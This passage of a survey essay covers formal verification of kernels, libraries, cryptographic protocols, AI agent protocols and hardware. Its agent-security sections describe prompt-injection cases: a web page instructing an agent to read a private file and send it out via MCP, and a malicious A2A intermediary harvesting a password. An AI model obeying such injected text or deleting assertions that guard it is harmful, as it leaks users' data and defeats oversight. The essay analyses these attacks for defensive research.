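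AI agents wrote the proofs, which run to about 1.6 million lines. The project took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall plan and wrote prompts about three times as long as their paper. The theorem states a safety property, which a system that printed nothing would satisfy, so they ran the real kernel in a simulator to confirm that it does print. The theorem doesn't cover information leaks between processes, or chips that reorder memory operations more freely than the proof's model allows.

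### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied machine-level proofs to much more widely used software, and Anthropic published the results on 22 October 2026. They started from existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source libraries. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a string of bytes to a library. A fuzzer runs it on huge numbers of random inputs and reports any crash.

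The test already contains a simple specification, which is that no input should make it fail. Anthropic and Theorem turned this into a theorem of roughly the following form:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test program, run on x in the model, exits normally

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code). There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of this size, so a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved such theorems for 239 tests across 123 libraries in a few weeks.

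The theorems are about compiled RISC-V programs, so the trusted base includes the model of the machine but not the compiler. The model describes the RISC-V instructions, the parts of Linux that the programs use, and a fixed amount of memory. The proof checker Rocq checked every proof, so nobody had to read them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives their total length as 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The xv6 proof needed about 183 lines per instruction, probably in part because it covers several cores running at once and much more than the absence of crashes.

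While attempting the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. OpenNET mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. This is good evidence that the proofs cover more than the tests did. Reusing the tests also avoids much of the difficulty of writing a specification, but the theorems have the same limits as the tests. If a test checks only for crashes, a library that always returns the wrong answer can still be proved to pass it. The proof also doesn't cover programs that call the library's functions differently from the test.

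The same project included two stronger specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to the published standard for its data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal semantics of the language. That semantics could be wrong, so the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed on 99.95% of the programs and differed on about 850. OpenNET describes the differences as known edge cases.

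The model leaves out concurrent programs, faulty hardware, and dynamic linking, in which a program loads a shared copy of a library when it starts. The last omission matters because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual Linux version of the standard C library. The proofs cover programs built for RISC-V with musl, a simpler alternative to glibc, so the machine instructions are different even if the source code is the same.

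*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to get closer to ordinary computers by modelling x86 in Lean. The two security companies began in mid-September 2026, and by the end of October they had a proof about the complete run of a small program that uses glibc. String comparison shows why x86 is harder. musl's version has 14 RISC-V instructions with 4 jumps, while the version glibc selected for the companies' processor has 316 instructions with 45 jumps.

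Their theorem also has more exceptions. It assumes one particular processor, assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up. The program is still single-threaded and statically linked, so neither project covers the way most people run these libraries.

### Where verified systems have failed

In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues described Csmith, a program that generates random C programs with no undefined behaviour, compiles them with several compilers and compares the results. It found more than 325 bugs in C compilers, including GCC and LLVM. It also tested CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the C program should.

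Yang and colleagues found errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. Some were in the front end, which reads the C code before the verified stages begin. Another came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which did not limit the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits. After CompCert's developers fixed the front end, the researchers found no further case in about six years of computer time in which it silently produced a wrong program. It was the only compiler in the study for which they found no such errors.

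In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results to clients. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the protocols to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None were in the verified protocols. In one system, a crash at the wrong moment could lose data because the unverified code replaced a file on disk unsafely. In another, the tools could report success when the prover had crashed.

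These results support Chlipala's case for proving more layers together, since most of the bugs were at boundaries between verified and unverified parts. They also show that these boundaries are worth testing. A tool that Fonseca and colleagues built to test only such boundaries detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

Readers can also easily overestimate how much a project has verified. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced work to verify all the core chips of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a RISC-V program ran correctly. A "chip" here is a set of equations, not a piece of silicon. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work established strong security properties for only certain parts of the system.

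### A semantics for machine learning

A neural network is also a program, and its basic operations have simple definitions. A typical layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of learned weights W, adds further learned numbers b, and replaces any negative result with zero:

yᵢ = max(0, Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ)

With exact numbers, this formula is a complete semantics for the layer. But computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Near 100 million, the usual 32-bit format can represent only multiples of 8, so it can't represent 100,000,001. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000 again, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1.

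The IEEE 754 standard fixes the result of each addition, but the Σ in the formula does not fix the order of the additions, which can change the total. Graphics processors add in whatever order is convenient for the hardware. A proof about the formula may therefore not hold for a chip that computes it, a mismatch like the one between the two teams with different versions of C. An exact semantics has to specify an order, allow every result that some order could produce, or include a proven bound on the error.

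Researchers have begun to write such definitions. TorchLean, a 2026 framework, defines neural networks in Lean together with an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, so that people can run a network and prove things about it using the same definition. The documentation for ONNX, a common file format for trained networks, describes most operations in English. A working group is now writing precise definitions of some of these operations for safety-critical uses such as aircraft.

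This work makes it possible to state exactly what a network computes, and so to prove things about trained networks. But it doesn't explain how the network's internal parts relate to its task. In the payment program, somebody can state and prove the purpose of the list of approvals, which is that every entry matches an earlier approve event. Suppose a network scores emails for fraud, and one of its internal units computes h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). The semantics gives the value of h for every email, but not whether a high value means "asks for money", "written in a hurry" or nothing that has a name.

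The unit's values have no fixed scale. Suppose the next layer multiplies h by 3. If a programmer doubles the weights that feed into the unit, so that it computes max(0, 4x₁ − 2x₂), and halves the 3 to 1.5, the network still gives the same output for every email. But a rule such as "raise an alarm when h is above 5" would now flag different emails.

This limits how far Chlipala's method can go inside a network. Nobody has to trust the specifications in the middle, but somebody still has to write them, because engineers keep such proofs manageable by proving each component separately. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could work through xv6 one function at a time because its programmers had written each function for a specific purpose. Training does not divide a network this way. A researcher's proposal that some unit detects requests for money is a hypothesis to test on examples, like a claim about how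 Python behaves, and the definition of "request for money" has to come from outside the network.

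## What carries over from cryptographic protocol verification

A cryptographic protocol is an exchange of messages that lets parties prove who they are, or agree on a secret key, over a network that others can tamper with. Researchers who verify protocols begin with an adversary model, an exact statement of what an attacker can see, send and compute. They then try to prove that no attacker within those limits can succeed. In the notation S ∥ E ⊨ φ, the attacker is part of the environment E, so the proof covers every attack the model allows, including those nobody has thought of. An AI agent that reads strangers' emails and web pages needs a similar guarantee.

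### The Dolev-Yao attacker

The standard attacker, from Dolev and Yao's *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983), can read, block, alter and invent messages on the network. The attacker is also a legitimate user, so honest people may start conversations with them. The model treats encryption as perfect, so anyone can encrypt a message with Ana's public key, but only Ana can decrypt it. In *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (2022), Paulson defends this assumption by arguing that no protocol could be secure without it and that the attacks of interest bypass encryption.

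In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, such an attacker learns a secret without breaking the encryption. Ana sends the bank a secret encrypted with the bank's public key. The bank confirms receipt by encrypting the secret for the sender and returning it. An attacker intercepts Ana's message and sends the same encrypted text to the bank under their own name, so the bank encrypts the secret for the attacker. Putting the sender's name inside the encryption prevents this. Adding another layer of encryption to the repaired version makes the protocol breakable again, even though it looks like a further improvement.

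A verification tool represents the attacker's knowledge as a set of messages that grows by fixed rules. The attacker can join known messages, split joined ones, encrypt with any known key, and decrypt with the matching key. A secret is safe if no sequence of these steps and protocol messages adds it to the set. According to *AutoTam* (2026), no algorithm can decide secrecy for every protocol once the parties can generate new random values, so the tools rely on heuristics or limit the number of protocol runs.

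Tamarin and ProVerif are two of the main tools. *A Sound Translation from Tamarin to ProVerif* (2026) compares them on equivalent models. For protocols without XOR, they agreed in 237 of the 238 cases where both gave a definite answer, and the exception came from an incomplete translation. The comparison also uncovered a bug that could make ProVerif's proofs wrong, which its developers have fixed in the development version. The tool is therefore part of the trusted base, as Lean's kernel is.

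### Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder designed their 1978 protocol to assure two parties of each other's identity. Each party invents a nonce, a random number for use in one run only. Write {…}bank for a message encrypted with the bank's public key. If Ana and the bank already know each other's public keys, the protocol has three messages:

1. Ana → bank: {N₁, Ana}bank
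2. Bank → Ana: {N₁, N₂}Ana
3. Ana → bank: {N₂}bank

Only the bank can decrypt message 1, so when N₁ comes back, Ana seems to be talking to the bank. Only Ana can decrypt message 2, so when the bank receives N₂, it concludes that it is talking to Ana.

In 1996, Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, wrote this goal as a property of traces: the bank accepts a session with Ana only if Ana has already started one with the bank. It has the same form as the payment rule. The model checker FDR found a counterexample. Suppose Ana contacts a dishonest shop:

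| Step | Message | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana → shop: {N₁, Ana}shop | Ana starts an ordinary session with the shop |
| 2 | Shop, posing as Ana → bank: {N₁, Ana}bank | The shop re-encrypts Ana's message for the bank |
| 3 | Bank → Ana, but the shop intercepts it: {N₁, N₂}Ana | The bank replies to "Ana"; the shop can't read N₂ |
| 4 | Shop → Ana: {N₁, N₂}Ana | The shop forwards the reply, and Ana takes N₂ for the shop's nonce |
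| 5 | Ana → shop: {N₂}shop | Ana decrypts N₂ and gives it to the shop |
| 6 | Shop, posing as Ana → bank: {N₂}bank | The bank accepts the session as Ana's |

The attack breaks no encryption, and Ana follows the protocol exactly. It works only because Ana chose to contact the shop, so it can't occur in a model where every attacker is an outsider. The protocol had been in print for 17 years, and somebody had published an incorrect proof of it.

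Lowe's repair adds the bank's name to message 2, which becomes {N₁, N₂, bank}Ana. In step 4, Ana now expects the shop's name, finds the bank's, and stops. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol when one initiator and one responder each ran it once. Lowe then proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on this small one.

### Security games

The Dolev-Yao model leaves out attackers who guess part of a message or exploit a weak cipher. A security game covers them by letting the attacker compute anything within a time limit and measuring how often the attacker wins. This is the standard game for secrecy against an attacker who can choose messages and see their encryptions:

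1. A referee picks a secret key k at random.
2. The attacker submits any messages and receives their encryptions.
3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
4. The referee tosses a coin to choose b = 0 or 1, and returns an encryption of m_b.
5. The attacker may make more requests as in step 2, and then guesses b.

The attacker's advantage is |Pr[the guess is right] − ½|. The encryption scheme is secure if every attacker whose running time is polynomial in the key length n has a negligible advantage, meaning that for every constant c, the advantage stays below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough.

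Suppose a scheme encrypts a message the same way every time. The attacker requests an encryption of "approve", submits "approve" and "decline" as the two messages, and checks whether the referee's answer matches the earlier encryption. This attacker always wins, so the advantage is ½. A better scheme picks a fresh random r of n bits for each message m and sends r together with F_k(r) ⊕ m. F_k is a function that depends on the key and has random-looking outputs, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ.

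To prove the better scheme secure, a cryptographer changes the game slightly and bounds the effect. Replace F_k with a truly random function. If this changes the attacker's chance of winning by ε, the attacker can be used to tell F_k from a random function, and the assumption about F is that nobody can do this with more than negligible success. In the new game, the referee's answer reveals nothing about b unless its r also appeared in one of the attacker's q requests, which has probability at most q/2ⁿ. Therefore

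advantage ≤ ε + q/2ⁿ

With n = 128 and a trillion requests (about 2⁴⁰), the second term is about 2⁻⁸⁸. The first term depends entirely on the assumption about F.

Bhargavan's *Formal Methods for Cryptography* describes CryptoVerif, a tool that checks such changes of game and calculates the bounds. It needs some human guidance and doesn't produce an attack when a proof fails. ProVerif does produce attacks, but only within the Dolev-Yao model, so protocol researchers often use both. The two approaches can also support each other. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) proved that Lowe's repaired protocol remains secure when standard, provably secure encryption replaces perfect encryption.

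### TLS 1.3 and analysis during design

TLS is the protocol that secures web connections. Researchers repeatedly broke earlier versions after millions of people were already using them. The Internet Engineering Task Force worked with researchers on version 1.3 through 28 drafts between April 2014 and August 2018, and Bhargavan lists published analyses of eight of those drafts.

Cas Cremers and colleagues, for example, analysed draft 10 of TLS 1.3 with Tamarin. When they added a proposed feature that let a client authenticate later in the session, they found that an attacker could impersonate the client when a session resumed. They reported this to the working group while the design could still change.

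A machine-checked model is also easier to reuse than a proof on paper. Engineers later wanted TLS to hide which website a user is visiting, but an attacker could defeat many of the early proposals. Researchers took an existing ProVerif model of TLS 1.3, added the new mechanism and the privacy goal, and alternated between finding attacks and fixing the design. They then proved the privacy property under many conditions and checked that the original guarantees still held.

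When the messaging service Signal added protection against future quantum computers, formal analysis also found two weaknesses in the written specification, one of which Signal's code already avoided. Going from the formal specification to a revised design with proofs took one month. Bhargavan calls this an easy case because the protocol has two parties, one message and fewer than ten cryptographic operations.

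### The proof that missed KRACK

WPA2 is a protocol that protects Wi-Fi connections. A device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that the key stays secret and that an attacker can't forge the messages. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the key reinstallation attack, or KRACK, which lets an attacker decrypt traffic without learning the key.

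The device installs the key when it receives message 3, starts numbering its packets, and replies with message 4. If the attacker blocks message 4, the access point resends message 3. The device then reinstalls the key and restarts the numbering.

The packet number serves as r in the encryption scheme above, so repeating it with the same key is a serious mistake. Two packets with the same key and number are encrypted as F_k(r) ⊕ m and F_k(r) ⊕ m′. Combining them with ⊕ cancels F_k(r) and leaves m ⊕ m′. An attacker who can guess m, perhaps because it is a standard website request, can then calculate m′.

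The attack does not contradict the proof, because the key stayed secret and the attacker forged nothing. But the model had no event for installing a key, so nobody could use it to state that a device installs each key only once. In 2020, Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a Tamarin model that includes key installation and packet numbers and is detailed enough to reveal the attack. They used it to prove that the patched protocol is secure.

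### The author of a web page as the attacker

Someone who plants a prompt injection in a web page that an AI agent will read resembles the Dolev-Yao attacker, since both can send any message they like to an honest party. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the Dolev-Yao attacker three extra powers: planting instructions in content, exaggerating what a tool or agent can do, and passing on more authority than they received.

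Researchers turned the written specifications of five protocols into formal models and used a model checker to look for violations. The protocols included the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents delegate tasks to one another. In the main example, an agent uses one MCP server to fetch web pages and another to read files. A page contains hidden instructions for the agent to read a private file and send its contents out through the first server. Each call is valid, and neither server has malfunctioned.

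Of 55 combinations of a protocol and a security check, 35 failed, 10 passed and 10 did not apply. Tests on real software confirmed 12 of the failures. When the researchers combined protocols in pairs, 30 of 43 security requirements failed. These totals need careful interpretation because many of the checks are requirements the researchers added, not ones in the protocols. A clearer failure is that MCP requires servers to sanitize tool output, but the official software kit does not, and five test injections passed through unchanged.

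It is also unclear what sanitizing should mean here. In an SQL injection attack, a database treats part of a user's input as a command. Programmers can prevent this reliably because the database language has a fixed grammar. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) points out that in prompt injection the "parser" is a language model, whose behaviour is probabilistic. No grammar separates an instruction to the model from a sentence that merely mentions one.

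In these formal models, an injected instruction always takes effect, so the results describe the consequences of a successful injection, not its likelihood. The models are small, with at most 12 operations per run. A counterexample is still useful at that size, but a passed check does not show that the property holds for larger systems.

In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) considered a different A2A adversary, one who follows every rule in the specification, including the optional ones. With help from AI models, they reduced the specification to a diagram of 37 states and 76 transitions and searched it for attacks. Human experts confirmed 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities the method proposed, a total inferred from the stated precision of 73.3%. Without the diagram, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested nine attacks, all of which broke at least one rule of the protocol.

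One of the 11 is close to Lowe's attack. A user gives a task to agent A, which passes it to a malicious agent B, which passes it to agent C. C needs a password for an outside service and sends a request back along the chain. The request doesn't state who needs the password, so it appears to the user to come from A. The user supplies the password, and B can copy it as it passes through. In both attacks, an intermediary gets an honest party to hand over a secret because a message doesn't name its origin. Lotfi and colleagues propose a repair that also matches Lowe's, a signed record of who started the task and who passed it on.

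They didn't use ProVerif or similar tools, reasoning that those tools assume an attacker on the network and not a compliant participant. That overstates the difference, since Dolev and Yao's attacker is also a legitimate user, and Lowe's attack depends on the attacker being one.

### Proofs that cover every injection

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) is the closest match to the cryptographers' method. It presents a theory with about 31,600 lines of machine-checked definitions and proofs. In this theory, the attacker writes the untrusted content and also chooses which texts the language model treats as instructions and when it obeys them. A theorem that holds for all such choices needs no assumption about how well the model was trained to resist prompt injection.

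Useful agents reveal some private data on purpose, so the goal can't be non-interference. Suppose Ana's assistant gives her free times to anyone who asks for a meeting. Dongol compares the assistant with an imaginary reference agent, which has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever an attacker can use it to distinguish two possible values of Ana's secrets, some input would also let the attacker distinguish them using the reference agent. An injected "send me the calendar" is harmless by this definition, because an ordinary meeting request would get the same answer. An injected "also include the password reset code" causes a leak, because the reference agent never sends the code.

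Dongol's main theorem concerns a "fence", a monitor that withdraws tools. If the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first time the agent reads untrusted content, and never gives those tools back, then every plan is relatively secure. The theorem has several conditions:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content.
- Each injected instruction causes a single tool call.
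- The moments at which the model obeys do not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing.

A fence greatly limits an agent that has to send something after reading its mail. One alternative is to ask the user for approval, but the protection depends on exactly what the user approves. If Ana approves "the next message", an injected instruction can use her approval to send private data instead. If she approves the exact text, an injected message gets through only if it is identical to that text.

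Even exact approval can leak a little information through timing. Suppose the injection makes the agent try to send a private value s just before it sends Ana's approved reply. If s differs from the reply, the monitor blocks the injected message and the reply goes out as planned. If s equals the reply, the injected message goes out one step early and the monitor blocks the planned one. The attacker receives the same message either way, but can learn whether s equals the reply by measuring when it arrives. Dongol proves that this agent is relatively secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, and insecure against one who also measures timing.

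The definition can also be too permissive. Suppose the reference agent lets the attacker guess Ana's PIN and says whether each guess is right. For any two PINs, some guess tells them apart, so an injected instruction that reveals the entire PIN counts as relatively secure. Dongol therefore also defines a stricter version, in which the reference agent's input can't depend on the secret. Both versions cover only leaks, so an injection that makes the payment agent send money to a stranger without revealing anything is outside the theory and needs a rule such as φ.

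### Checking a stronger party

In an interactive proof, a method cryptographers and complexity theorists developed in the 1980s, a weak verifier questions a prover who may be far more powerful and may lie. Suppose the prover claims that two diagrams of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks a diagram at random, relabels its dots at random, and asks the prover which diagram it came from. If the claim is true, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If it is false, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. The verifier never has to work out whether the diagrams are different, and the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

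AI safety researchers want something similar for questions that people can't answer unaided. One approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue over a claim, break it into smaller claims, and leave a person to judge only a small piece. A dishonest debater can exploit this by presenting a false claim as a long chain of steps that contains at least one error neither debater can find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025), proposes a protocol to deal with this. One AI, the prover, breaks up the claim. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is right, and the prover picks one of those estimates to dispute. The estimator no longer has to find the mistake, because small doubts about each step add up. If it gives each of 1,000 independent steps a probability of 99.9%, the probability that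 all of them are right is about 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The proof assumes stability, which roughly means that the main claim doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. The person's judgement of the final small piece also has to be reliable, whereas the verifier of the diagrams only has to compare an answer with a recorded choice.

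### Does any proved specification rule out code injection?

Chlipala, whose argument for verifying all the layers of a system together appeared earlier, claims a further benefit for such proofs. In a code-injection attack, the attacker sends input that the system ends up running as part of its program. There are many techniques, and attackers keep inventing new ones. But Chlipala (2018), in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, argues that proving almost any theorem about a program rules out the most common vulnerabilities. The argument has three premises:

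1. The proof covers every run of the real system, whatever input an attacker sends.
2. The specification forbids at least one behaviour that some program could produce on that system.
3. An attacker who can inject code can run any program, including one that produces the forbidden behaviour.

Suppose a service adds positive numbers, and its specification requires only that every output be positive. An attacker who could inject code could make the service print zero, which would violate the specification. A proof that every run satisfies the specification therefore rules out code injection, even though the specification doesn't mention it.

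The reasoning is valid and spares the designer from listing every technique, but its first premise is hard to satisfy. The verified zlib library described earlier had a sound proof, but the runtime beneath it had a memory error. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (Dodds, 2022) reports that proofs of commercial software may assume that the compiler is correct and that nobody attacks the processor's internals. Some also assume fixed data sizes.

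Timing leaks are outside the argument because the attacker doesn't need to change any output. Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on processors published in 2018, exploit the way a processor runs instructions before determining whether it should. The processor discards the unneeded work, but traces remain in its cache, and an attacker can read secrets from them by timing memory accesses. The adding service could leak this way even if every output stayed positive. Chlipala's remedy is to include times in the semantics and the hardware in the proof. The specification must also restrict the times, because just recording them would allow any delay.

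An attack with a limited effect doesn't meet the third premise. Suppose a bug lets an attacker delay Ana's approved payments, but do nothing else. The property φ still holds, even if the delay makes her lose her rented flat. Chlipala replies that either the corrupted data was unimportant or the attacker can use it to violate the specification. That is true only if the specification includes everything important. The premise also fails when injected code can't cause the behaviour the specification forbids. If the proof covers only the program between the language model and the bank, an attacker could take over the agent's email reader completely without causing an unapproved payment.

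Prompt injection doesn't inject code. The language model's program and weights stay the same, and the model still turns text into text. An attacker who controls the model gains the model's powers, not the computer's. If the model can send emails and no specification restricts them, it can obey an instruction to send Ana's balance to a stranger without violating any specification. If a verified program checks every payment order, φ holds whatever instructions the model obeys. The specification therefore prevents the harms it forbids and no others, without the extra protection that the argument gives against code injection. Chlipala accepts a limit of this kind: the argument covers learned components only if they are implementation details that the top specification doesn't mention.

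### Fixed programs and hardness assumptions

Protocol verification depends on honest parties that follow short, fixed programs. In the Needham-Schroeder protocol, Ana sends a message, checks the reply and sends another, so a tool can explore every way of interleaving her steps with the attacker's. Most AI agents instead choose their steps as they go. Dongol's theory leaves out agents whose model chooses every call, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with. Fixing the plan in advance, as Meijer proposes, would make an agent more like a protocol party.

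A proof in a security game also needs a hardness assumption, for example that nobody can tell F_k from a random function. It is easy to define a similar game for prompt injection, in which the attacker writes a web page and wins if the agent makes a forbidden call. But cryptographers can bound the attacker's chances by reducing the game to a problem that many people have tried and failed to solve, and nobody has found such a problem for language models. The evidence so far suggests that attackers can win. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers bypassed twelve recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks by adapting to each one.

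Hardness assumptions can also turn out to be wrong. SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, relied on a problem cryptographers believed was hard. In *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2022), Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to solve it and recovered a SIKE key on an ordinary computer in about an hour. Because the assumptions of a cryptographic theorem are explicit, engineers can work out which systems such a discovery affects.

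## What carries over from hardware verification

A chip maker that finds a fault in finished silicon may have to replace the chips, whereas a software company can send out a correction overnight. In 1994 users learned that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong because a table built into the chip lacked a few entries. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 it returned 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel's 1994 annual report records a pretax charge of $475 million for replacing and writing off processors. Intel then verified the arithmetic circuits of most of its later processors.

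Most AI systems run as services, so their developers can correct them as cheaply as other software. The economics are closer to a chip's when a single mistake does irreversible harm, or when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Proof in place of testing at Intel

Before manufacture, engineers can test a chip only by simulating it, which is slow. A simulation of the whole Intel Core i7 ran at 2 or 3 clock cycles per second, while the finished chip ran at 2.66 billion. All the simulation that a large server farm did before manufacture covered as many cycles as one real chip runs in a few minutes. A single instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs.

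*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how Intel used proof as the main check on the chip's execution engine, a large part of the chip that carries out more than 2,700 kinds of basic instruction. The team did some simple tests early on, but dropped the usual later stage, in which testers steer random inputs towards a long list of interesting situations.

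The engineers mainly used symbolic simulation, which feeds a circuit variables instead of zeros and ones. For a circuit that adds two bits, a and b, one symbolic run gives the sum digit as a ⊕ b and the carry as "a and b", which covers all four combinations of inputs. The tool then compares these expressions with the specification. Where parts of the engine depended on each other's earlier results, the engineers also needed an induction like the one for the payment program. The claim they had to prove by induction had about 800 components.

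The project took about 20 person-years, with a team perhaps slightly larger than a normal testing team. Three bugs reached the silicon, fewer than in any other major part of the chip:

- A specification left open whether a certain signal should occur, and the circuit got it wrong for negative infinity.
- A setting meant for one of two simultaneous threads overwrote the other's. The team had not yet verified that piece of logic when the design went to the factory.
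- The engine followed its agreed protocol with the memory unit correctly, but the protocol itself produced the wrong kind of error.

Tests of the whole chip caught two more bugs that the proofs had missed. Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five bugs to incorrect specifications and two to unfinished work. So the world-specification gap exists in hardware too, even though Intel had two volumes of written instruction definitions to start from.

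Kaivola and colleagues also argue that proof is hard to justify in addition to thorough testing. Testing finds most of the bugs first, and the few that remain occur in obscure cases that only a laborious proof will reach. An AI developer who adds proofs to an existing test programme may likewise find few further bugs for the effort. Proof is easier to justify when an attacker will deliberately search for those cases.

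Intel kept using the method. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) describes comprehensive verification of execution engines as standard practice in virtually all Core projects over two decades, and extends the same tools to data leaks in response to Spectre and Meltdown.

Elsewhere in the industry, formal tools are common but far from universal. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* summarizes a 2022 survey of 980 engineers, who reported proving properties in 35% of chip designs and using automatic formal checks in 32%. Another SemiWiki article attributes about half of reported formal use to ready-made checks, which need less expertise than writing properties.

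The first manufactured version of a chip still usually needs a redesign. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported that theirs didn't, down from 14.4% in 2024. The 2022 figure was 24%, but the survey's recruitment method has since changed. The executive summary, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), reports 320 chip respondents, with especially many from processor and AI-accelerator projects, which may be harder than average. The survey doesn't identify a cause or show that proofs are unreliable. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* suggests that a chip can fail where its parts interact even if every block is correct and every formal property has passed.

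### Assertions written with the design

An assertion is a property that a designer writes into the design itself. This one is in SystemVerilog, a common hardware language:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) request |-> ##[1:3] grant);
```

A SystemVerilog assertion can require that whenever "request" is on at a clock tick, "grant" is on at one of the next three ticks. A simulator reports any test that violates the assertion, and a formal tool can try to prove that no input violates it. A 2022 survey found that 72% of projects used SystemVerilog assertions, about twice the share that proved properties, so engineers probably test many assertions without proving them.

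The method carries over easily to the ordinary code around an AI model. In the payment program, a developer could put this line directly before the order to the bank:

```
assert approved[i] == amount and not paid[i]
```

Tests will exercise an assertion in a payment program, a prover can try to show that it never fails, and at runtime it can stop a bad payment. It also serves as a warning to anyone who later changes the code. If an AI agent maintains the program, the assertion needs to be somewhere the agent can't edit, since the agent could otherwise remove the warning by deleting the assertion.

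There is much less to assert inside a trained network than inside a hardware design. A developer can require that a list of probabilities adds up to 1, or that no value overflows. But nobody designed the internal units for particular purposes, so there is no intended behavior for an assertion to record.

### Equivalence checking

Engineers often rewrite a circuit to make it smaller or faster, and then need to know that it still does the same thing. An equivalence checker feeds the same inputs to both versions, compares their outputs, and uses a solver to search for an input on which they differ. Suppose the original computes (a and b) or (a and c), and the new version computes a and (b or c). The two versions agree on every input. If the engineer had written a or (b and c) by mistake, the solver would return a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, for which the original gives 0 and the new version gives 1.

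The closest AI counterpart is compression. To run a network on a small device, developers round its weights to fewer digits (quantization) or remove some of its units (pruning). Demanding identical outputs would fail almost every compressed network, so researchers use looser conditions. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, compare three:

- **ε-equivalence:** for every input in a chosen region, the two networks' outputs differ by less than ε.
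- **Top-1 equivalence:** both networks always choose the same category.
- **Confidence-based equivalence:** both choose the same category whenever the original is at least δ confident, for example 90%.

A compressed model can choose differently from the original even when their scores are close. If the original scores an email 0.501 for "fraud" and 0.499 for "genuine", a change of 0.002 in each score can reverse the answer. A more confident choice can withstand larger changes. At 90% confidence, the top score leads every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If compression moves each score by at most 1, the lead shrinks by at most 2 and the choice stays the same.

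Comparing the networks layer by layer gives much tighter bounds on the difference between their outputs than analysing each one separately. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), its compressed version computes max(0, 2.1x₁ − x₂), and both inputs are between 0 and 1. Analysed separately, the outputs range from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 2.1, which allows a difference of up to 2.1. But before the max is applied, the two differ by only 0.1x₁, and applying it never increases the difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.1.

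Teuber and colleagues built VeryDiff, a tool based on this idea, and compared it with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. The table shows how many equivalences each tool proved.

| Networks | Condition | VeryDiff | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, about 300 units | ε-equivalence | 150 | 121 |
| Handwritten digits | ε-equivalence | 352 | 175 |
| Particle detection at CERN | Confidence-based | 77 | 18 |

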